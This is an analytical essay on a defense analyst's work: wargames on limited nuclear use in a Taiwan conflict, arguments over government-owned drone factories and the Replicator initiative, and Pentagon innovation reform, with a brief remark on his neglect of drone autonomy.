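At the start of the war, both sides have plenty of conventional missiles and little need for anything else. After several weeks, the best missiles are scarce, and nuclear weapons gain military value as conventional forces decline. A single nuclear weapon can destroy a large target, such as an airfield, that would otherwise take many conventional missiles, and it remains effective when the fighting has damaged the intelligence and command systems that precise conventional weapons rely on.

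The geography of the Pacific makes nuclear use seem less harmful. In the Cold War, both sides planned to use many nuclear weapons against large armies in central Europe, often near towns. In the Pacific, the main targets would be ships at sea and airfields on small islands. An attacker would need only a few weapons and could explode them in the air. Modern missiles could deliver a bomb of about 20 kilotons, roughly as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, precisely enough to limit the harm to civilians.

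Some conventional attacks could carry a greater risk of escalation than some nuclear ones. For example, a conventional strike on a missile base in mainland China might alarm Beijing more than a small nuclear strike on a warship would alarm Washington. If both sides saw things this way, a limited nuclear strike could seem like the safer choice. Metrick told The Washington Times (2024) that nuclear use was plausible as "either a substitute for conventional arms or as a gamble for termination."

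The model explains why a leader might reason this way, but it does not show when one risk would exceed the other. It also assumes that the victim would see a limited strike as limited. Guam is American territory, and a strike on a carrier could kill 5,000 sailors. The Economist noted that the authors themselves called the president's response "the fundamental, unknowable component."

Information about the Chinese side is also limited. There was little evidence in 2024 that China had low-yield nuclear weapons, and the study found almost no public information on how many tactical warheads it had. The evidence on missiles was better. According to Pentagon reports cited in the study, China's force of intermediate-range missile launchers grew from no more than 30 in 2018 to 500 in 2023. The DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. The missile evidence shows that China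 could deliver low-yield nuclear weapons in large numbers if it built them, but not that it plans to.

### Findings and recommendations

The American teams had trouble finding a good response. China could target many American bases and ships, but most of the attractive Chinese targets were on the mainland, where a nuclear strike carried a much higher risk of general nuclear war. The few targets that were less risky to strike were mainly Chinese warships and bases on disputed reefs. By day 45, the United States had run out of its most advanced conventional missiles and had no nuclear antiship missile.

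Its other nuclear weapons had drawbacks too. Bombers and fighters were vulnerable and were also needed for conventional missions. Submarines are hard to detect, so they are poorly suited to sending a visible warning. The players regarded nuclear strikes on American allies as turning points.

The authors concluded that exchanges of nonstrategic weapons might continue without leading to general nuclear war. Two games are weak evidence for this, because even if such exchanges led to it half the time, there would be a one in four chance that neither game ended in general war.

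Their most controversial recommendation was that the United States should consider developing a small number of nuclear-tipped antiship weapons. According to The Washington Times, the options included nuclear versions of the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile and the Maritime Strike Tomahawk. They also wanted the Air Force to practice moving nuclear weapons to the Pacific visibly and quickly, and American officials to plan with Japan and Australia for the aftermath of nuclear use. To keep the United States from depending on nuclear weapons, they called for many more conventional munitions, including cheap, "good enough" weapons and ones that can damage a wide area. They also recommended continued talks with China.

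### The dispute over new nuclear weapons

Matthew Cancian (not Mark Cancian, who worked with Metrick at CSIS) made the arms-control case against new weapons of this kind in *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). He drew on 15 games about an invasion of Taiwan, run by CSIS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which the players decided for themselves whether to use nuclear weapons. His article doesn't name *Over the Brink*, but the two sets of games lead to opposite advice on theater nuclear weapons.

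| | CNAS games | Cancian's games |
|---|---|---|
| Number of games | 2 | 15 |
| Year of the scenario | 2032 | 2028 |
| Decision to use nuclear weapons first | Scripted for China | Left to the players |
| Chinese nuclear use | Both games, by design | 7 of 15 China teams |
| American options for a nuclear response | Few suitable weapons for the less dangerous targets | Enough, in the view of every American team |
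| Advice on new theater nuclear weapons | Consider a small number for use against ships | Do not build them |

Cancian argued that new nuclear weapons would do harm because they would take money from the conventional forces that deter an invasion, tempt a president to use nuclear weapons first, and make arms control with China harder. In his games, the best outcomes came from diplomacy backed by nuclear force, not from using nuclear weapons on the battlefield.

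Cancian's games are stronger evidence on China's choices because the China teams had a choice. But he warned that the share of games with nuclear use is not an estimate of its probability in a real war. The players acted as military commanders, and political leaders might be more cautious. The results also partly support Metrick and his coauthors. The danger was clearest in weeks three to five, when a China team believed its invasion was failing, which is close to the situation in "Cold Stop." But some of Cancian's games escalated to global nuclear war, so they give less reason to expect that a nuclear exchange would stay limited.

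The disagreement about American options may come from the difference in targets. The one successful American retaliation in Cancian's games used eight warheads against Chinese troops on Taiwan, which existing weapons could reach. The CNAS players wanted to attack ships after their best conventional missiles had run out. A nuclear antiship missile would fill that gap, but so would a larger stock of conventional ones, which Cancian and *Over the Brink* both favor. Since conventional missiles would also help to deter an invasion and carry none of the nuclear risks, the case for buying them first is stronger. Metrick does not appear to have published a reply to Cancian. *Over the Brink* proposed only a small number of nuclear weapons alongside a large conventional buildup.

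Two other studies support Metrick and his coauthors. The Atlantic Council's *A rising nuclear double-threat in East Asia*, which draws on two other tabletop exercises, warns that limited low-yield forces could leave the United States with only ineffective or excessive nuclear responses. Contributors to CSIS's Project Atom 2025, reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025), concluded that the United States might have to rely more on nuclear weapons to manage escalation in both short and long conflicts.

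In an exercise described in the Heritage Foundation's *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan*, the American team sent nuclear-capable aircraft with B61 bombs to Kunsan in South Korea and Kadena in Japan as a signal. In the next turn, China threatened to strike Guam and told American allies that hosting such forces made them legitimate targets. Japan and South Korea would have to accept that risk before the United States could use their bases in this way.

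## Arguments about drones, production and military innovation

In *Over the Brink*, Metrick and his coauthors called for cheap weapons partly because a long war would use up the expensive ones. About a year earlier, Metrick had considered who would make such weapons. Breaking Defense published his article *For Replicator to work, the Pentagon needs to directly help with production* on September 7, 2023, ten days after Hicks announced the Replicator initiative. Replicator was to supply attritable systems, meaning drones and other uncrewed systems cheap enough that commanders can accept losing them. Metrick called the initiative a "laudable concept" but argued that the Pentagon should also pay for new factories and own them.

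### The case for government-owned factories

Metrick argues that the small drones Ukraine uses in huge numbers lack the range for a war over Taiwan. He expected American forces in such a war to operate at least 100 to 200 nautical miles away (about 185 to 370 kilometers), with the nearest American territory some 1,500 nautical miles away. Either a larger ship or aircraft would have to carry the small drones to the fight, or the United States would have to use larger drones.

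Metrick thought larger drones were more likely. Longer range requires more fuel or bigger batteries, and a drone that has to hit defended, moving or hardened targets may need to be larger still. These drones cost more than small ones, take longer to build and have more complicated supply chains. They are also designed for military use, so a manufacturer can't count on civilian customers.

He then argued that no company had a good business reason to build a factory that would make thousands of them in two years, unless it had high profit margins, very cheap capital or a long-term use for the plant. Suppose a factory costs $1 billion and makes 5,000 drones in two years. If orders then stop, the company has to recover $200,000 of the factory's cost from each drone, on top of materials and labor. If orders instead last ten years at the same rate, this falls to $40,000.

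Metrick concluded that the government would have to invest directly in plants it would own. This is the weakest step in his argument, because he didn't explain why ownership would be better than guaranteeing purchases for many years, lending at low interest or paying a higher price. With these, the government could provide any of the three things he said a company would need. One possible reason for ownership is that the government can keep a plant available between wars, when a company might close it.

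His historical examples give this some support. In the Heavy Press Program of the 1950s, the government spent over $2 billion in today's money on giant presses that shape large metal parts. In Metrick's view, they have been vital to the American aerospace industry ever since. Air Force Plant 4, which the government built in World War II to make B-24 bombers, now makes the F-35 fighter. The government owns the plant and a contractor runs it.

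These examples show that public investment in factories can bring benefits for decades, but Metrick chose successful cases. Also, a large press can shape parts for many generations of aircraft, while a production line for one type of drone may soon be out of date.

He suggested three kinds of site:

- The Pentagon could expand and retool part of an existing depot, for example Fleet Readiness Center East in North Carolina or Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma.
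- It could reclaim a site that the military had given up, for example the Stratford Army Engine Plant in Connecticut or the old naval air station at Alameda, California.
- It could convert a closed or underused car factory, such as the former General Motors plant at Lordstown, Ohio.

Metrick wrote that the options had different pros and cons but didn't say what they were or choose an option. Military factories do close, as the Stratford plant did.

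He found it hard to imagine such a factory costing more than $5 billion. He based this figure on a general comparison with commercial factories, not a cost model, and didn't specify which drones the factory would make or how many. He added that $5 billion was less than the other investments he had mentioned. It is less than the $6 billion that the Air Force had budgeted over five years for munitions production, but about twice the $2.4 billion program for the submarine industry and more than twice the cost of the Heavy Press Program.

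It is also about five times the budget of Replicator's first phase, which was roughly $1 billion over two years, according to Hicks and Sherman in *Move Fast and Scale*. Metrick couldn't have known this, because Hicks didn't disclose the total until March 2024. But if a $5 billion plant made only 5,000 drones, it would add $1 million to the cost of each, so his proposal makes sense only as a long-term investment in drone production.

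### Small drones closer to Taiwan

Metrick's premise about distance is weaker if American drones can start from allied territory. Bryan Clark, the former navy aide who commented on the 2016 submarine report, has suggested basing sea drones in Japan and the Philippines, according to The Aviationist's *Inspired By Ukraine, US And Taiwanese Visions Align On Sea Drone War* (2024). He also noted that the strait is narrow and Taiwan has few good landing sites, so an invasion fleet would have to pass through a bottleneck where some of the drones could wait like mines.

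Both countries would have to agree, however, and would risk Chinese strikes if they did. Even the nearest Japanese island is about 110 kilometers from Taiwan, which is too far for most small quadcopters.

In a February report for CNAS (2026), Pettyjohn and Campbell proposed that Taiwan use large numbers of uncrewed systems to turn the approaches to the island into a "hellscape" for an invasion fleet. According to Breaking Defense (2026), they urged Taiwan to spend more on such drones and less on "large, exquisite prestige weapons," although Taiwan would have trouble producing enough drones and its military had institutional problems.

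Metrick had already accepted that Taiwanese forces could use small quadcopters and sea drones, so he and Pettyjohn don't disagree about geography. In June 2024, she said the United States would be "playing an away game," as Saballa reported in *US Needs Longer-Range Drones for Potential China-Taiwan Conflict* (2024). Taiwan's use of small drones matters more for Metrick's conclusion about factories, because if they can meet much of the need, the United States needs fewer large drones and has less reason to build a plant for them.

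The Pentagon chose a mixture of systems for Replicator, and those made public by November 2024 included two small reconnaissance drones, the Ghost-X and the C-100, and an autonomous missile, the Barracuda-500, according to Axios' *These drones made the Pentagon's cut for Replicator* (2024). The Pentagon did not disclose details of other systems, including cheap long-range strike weapons and uncrewed vessels. It may have chosen small drones partly because companies could deliver them by the deadline. The organization that took over Replicator has since focused on larger attack drones, according to the Royal Australian Air Force's *'It's alive'*. This suggests that the Pentagon shares Metrick's view of what a Pacific war would require.

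### Private factories

Nadia Schadlow, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, made the main case against government drone factories in *Commercial Innovation, Not Government Production, Will Win the Drone War*. She was responding to SkyFoundry, a proposed government-owned facility under the Army that would make up to one million small drones. She thought an Army that built its own drones would lose touch with the private companies that improve them fastest. It would also compete with those companies for scarce motors, magnets and electronics, many of which come from China.

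She added that existing government plants had a maintenance and modernization backlog of roughly $3 billion, by some estimates. She proposed instead that the Pentagon commit in advance to buying drones, so that companies could raise the money for their own factories.

Schadlow and Metrick had different products in mind, and her article is not a direct reply to him. She noted that dozens of American companies make drones, while Metrick wanted public factories for larger military drones because he saw no commercial market for them. But her warning about old equipment applies to his suggestion of using depots, and purchase commitments could help makers of large drones too.

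Metrick thought orders mattered to investors. In November 2023, he said investors thought the Pentagon had improved at funding prototypes but was "absolutely terrible at getting it out into the field in numbers," as Albon reported in *Defense Innovation Unit to Host Replicator Technology Summit* (2023). If large orders would persuade investors, the Pentagon might not need to own the plants.

Anduril, a private defense technology company, is now a counterexample to Metrick's doubt that any company would invest heavily. It committed about $1 billion to a factory in Ohio called Arsenal-1, according to Robotics Press' *US Drone Manufacturing Infrastructure*. One of the factory's first products was to be the Fury, a large drone that flies alongside crewed fighters. In June 2026, Anduril and General Atomics won Air Force contracts to build the first such "drone wingmen," Novelly reported in *Anduril,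 General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* (2026).

Private capital can therefore pay for a factory that makes large military drones, at least for a rich company with a good chance of long-term orders, which was one of Metrick's conditions. The Fury is a much more substantial aircraft than the cheap, expendable systems he was writing about, so the example doesn't show whether companies would build factories for those.

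The Army told Military Times (2025) that SkyFoundry, part of its plan to field at least a million drones in two to three years, would be a public-private partnership in which the Army would do some of the manufacturing itself. DefenseScoop reported that a group of senators had proposed putting a government-run plant at Red River Army Depot in Texas.

Tobyhanna Army Depot in Pennsylvania has agreed to share its facilities with the company Darkhive to make drone parts, according to the U.S. Army's *Tobyhanna Army Depot enters first-of-its-kind arrangement for rapid sUAS component production*. The arrangement resembles Metrick's depot option, but it concerns small drones, which he thought industry could already make in large numbers. There is no sign that his article influenced it.

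### What Replicator delivered

Replicator's deadline was August 2025. Current and former officials suggested to DefenseScoop (2025) that hundreds of systems had reached the armed forces by then, well short of the "multiple thousands" Hicks had promised. Thousands more were on contract, according to MeriTalk. The Washington Times (2025) noted that the exact number is classified. The Pentagon has moved the initiative to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under US Special Operations Command.

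Hicks left office in January 2025. In June 2026, she and Aaron Sherman, her former speechwriter, wrote that Replicator had been on track when they left. They couldn't say whether it had met its goal on time, though they thought it might have since. They have an interest in Replicator's reputation, but they also cited a former official's statement that troops had received only hundreds of systems by June 2025.

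According to Responsible Statecraft, The Wall Street Journal found that some systems were so expensive or slow to make that the Pentagon couldn't buy enough of them. This is close to what Metrick had predicted. But the newspaper also found problems that a new factory would not have solved: some systems were unreliable, others were unfinished or only a concept when the Pentagon chose them, and the Pentagon struggled to get software that could command large numbers of different drones.

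Paul Scharre of CNAS described a different cause of high costs from the one Metrick gave. In October 2023, he warned Congress that the Pentagon tends to add requirements to cheap systems until they are no longer cheap. His testimony, *Obstacles and Opportunities for Transformative Change*, listed Metrick's article as further reading.

Congress also contributed to the delays. According to Hicks and Sherman, it passed the 2024 defense budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025, which largely froze spending by category.

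Replicator's shortfall is consistent with Metrick's argument but is weak evidence for it. The Pentagon never tried his proposal for a new factory. Hicks's team looked for companies that could expand existing production lines, and by November 2024 it had awarded contracts to more than 30 of them, three-quarters of which were not traditional defense contractors. Even if the Pentagon had accepted Metrick's proposal immediately, it would have had less than two years to fund, equip and staff the factory, which might have made few drones before the deadline.

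Numbers were much higher in 2026. The Pentagon delivered more than 25,000 systems to its command for the Middle East that year, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026), but more than 24,000 of these were for defense against drones. The rest included over 1,300 one-way attack drones and more than 100 uncrewed vessels.

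The Pentagon also planned to buy about 60,000 small drones from the winners of a competition in September, as Harper reported in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (2026). That would fit Metrick's view that small drones are much easier to mass-produce than long-range ones. But the Pentagon may want fewer of the larger drones because each costs more and can do more damage.

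### Capability, concept and process innovation

In a May 2024 article about organizations and innovation, Metrick complained that the Pentagon used the word "innovation" for everything from revolutionary weapons to small administrative savings, and that this made it hard for an office charged with "innovating" to know what to do. He proposed three categories of innovation, based on the problem each solves.

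Capability innovation uses new technology to solve a military problem. Metrick's examples included the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office, the company Anduril, and Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works, which designs advanced aircraft. Concept innovation combines existing equipment with new doctrine and training. The US Navy did this when it set up the TOPGUN school after its pilots performed poorly in air combat over Vietnam. Process innovation changes how the Pentagon runs itself, including how it sets requirements, plans budgets and pays its staff.

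He thought each kind needed a different organization and different support from leaders. A team that develops a missile in wartime, for instance, is badly suited to overhauling the payroll. This is sensible, but as Metrick acknowledged, large initiatives often fall into more than one category. The Pentagon used Replicator to buy new technology, and Hicks also wanted the program to change how the Pentagon buys things.

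Metrick considered process innovation the most neglected kind and perhaps the most important. He illustrated its value with a thought experiment in which reforms cost $700 million and save half a percent of the defense budget every year. He didn't state the size of the budget, but it was about $886 billion at the time:

$886 billion × 0.005 ≈ $4.4 billion a year

$4.4 billion ÷ $0.7 billion ≈ 6.3

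This matches his return of "over 6x." He said the savings would "net out to" $4.4 billion, but that figure does not subtract the cost of the reforms. If the reforms cost $700 million once, the net saving is about $3.7 billion in the first year and $4.4 billion in each later year.

The error doesn't weaken his argument, since a saving of even 0.08 percent would cover the cost within a year. The larger uncertainty is whether reforms at that price would save close to half a percent, and Metrick offered no evidence for either number. He also expected process innovation to speed up purchases, which could matter more than the savings.

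### The Defense Technology Task Force

The task force that Metrick ran as executive director published its report, CNAS's *Integration for Innovation*, on September 25, 2024. He wrote it with the task force's three chairs, Brown, Lord and Work. The report does not assign sections to individual authors, and not every member of the task force endorsed it.

After six meetings with people who had worked on successful and failed programs, the authors concluded that the Pentagon already had the legal authority to field new technology quickly. It did so only occasionally because its culture discouraged risk. They identified seven factors behind successful programs:

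- support from senior leaders
- a product team with real authority
- a clearly defined problem
- repeated testing with feedback from users
- skill in using the available types of contract
- an organization ready to take over the finished product
- consistent funding

The chairs had listed six of these in *Innovation Adoption for All*, published in War on the Rocks in April 2024. The new one was testing with users.

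The authors recommended that senior officials take personal responsibility for particular projects and report publicly on their progress. They wanted the armed services to rotate promising officers through operational, research and purchasing jobs. They also wanted more programs to develop equipment in short cycles, and asked Congress for funding that the Pentagon could move between projects within the year. They called these recommendations "deliberately broad," as Metrick had described his own in *Rolling the Iron Dice*.

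In his 2023 Replicator article, Metrick wrote that the United States lacked the factories to make the drones it needed. In the 2024 report, he and his coauthors instead wrote that "nonmaterial factors relating to people and process" were holding the Pentagon back, and they did not include government-owned factories among their four recommendations.

Both can be true, since a well-run program still needs somewhere to build its product, and the report covers all new technology while the article covers one class of drones. Metrick may also have compromised with coauthors such as Brown, a partner at Shield Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in defense technology.

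### Drones over Taiwan and the question of autonomy

According to CNAS, the June 2024 panel with Pettyjohn and Work covered the types of drones the United States would need in a war over Taiwan, how it would use them and how it could counter China's. No transcript or press quotation of Metrick's remarks has turned up. He didn't write the accompanying report, CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), so its conclusions can't be taken as his views.

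Metrick has written very little about autonomy in drones. In the Replicator article, he used "autonomous" mainly to describe what the Pentagon wanted to buy. He expected disputes over sensors, data links and payloads but took no side in them. He didn't discuss whether a person should approve each attack, how a drone would distinguish a warship from a ferry, or how the Pentagon should test the software.

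His May 2024 article doesn't mention autonomy. The task force's report lists "trusted artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomy" among 14 critical technologies, but none of its seven factors or four recommendations deals with human control or AI safety.

This omission also affects his argument about production. Jamming could cut off a drone from an operator 200 nautical miles away, and the drone would then have to turn back or continue without instructions. Pettyjohn and Campbell's plan for Taiwan depends on drones that remain effective despite heavy jamming. The more a drone has to do without an operator, the more its sensors, computers and testing are likely to cost, and Metrick left this out of his reasoning about factories.
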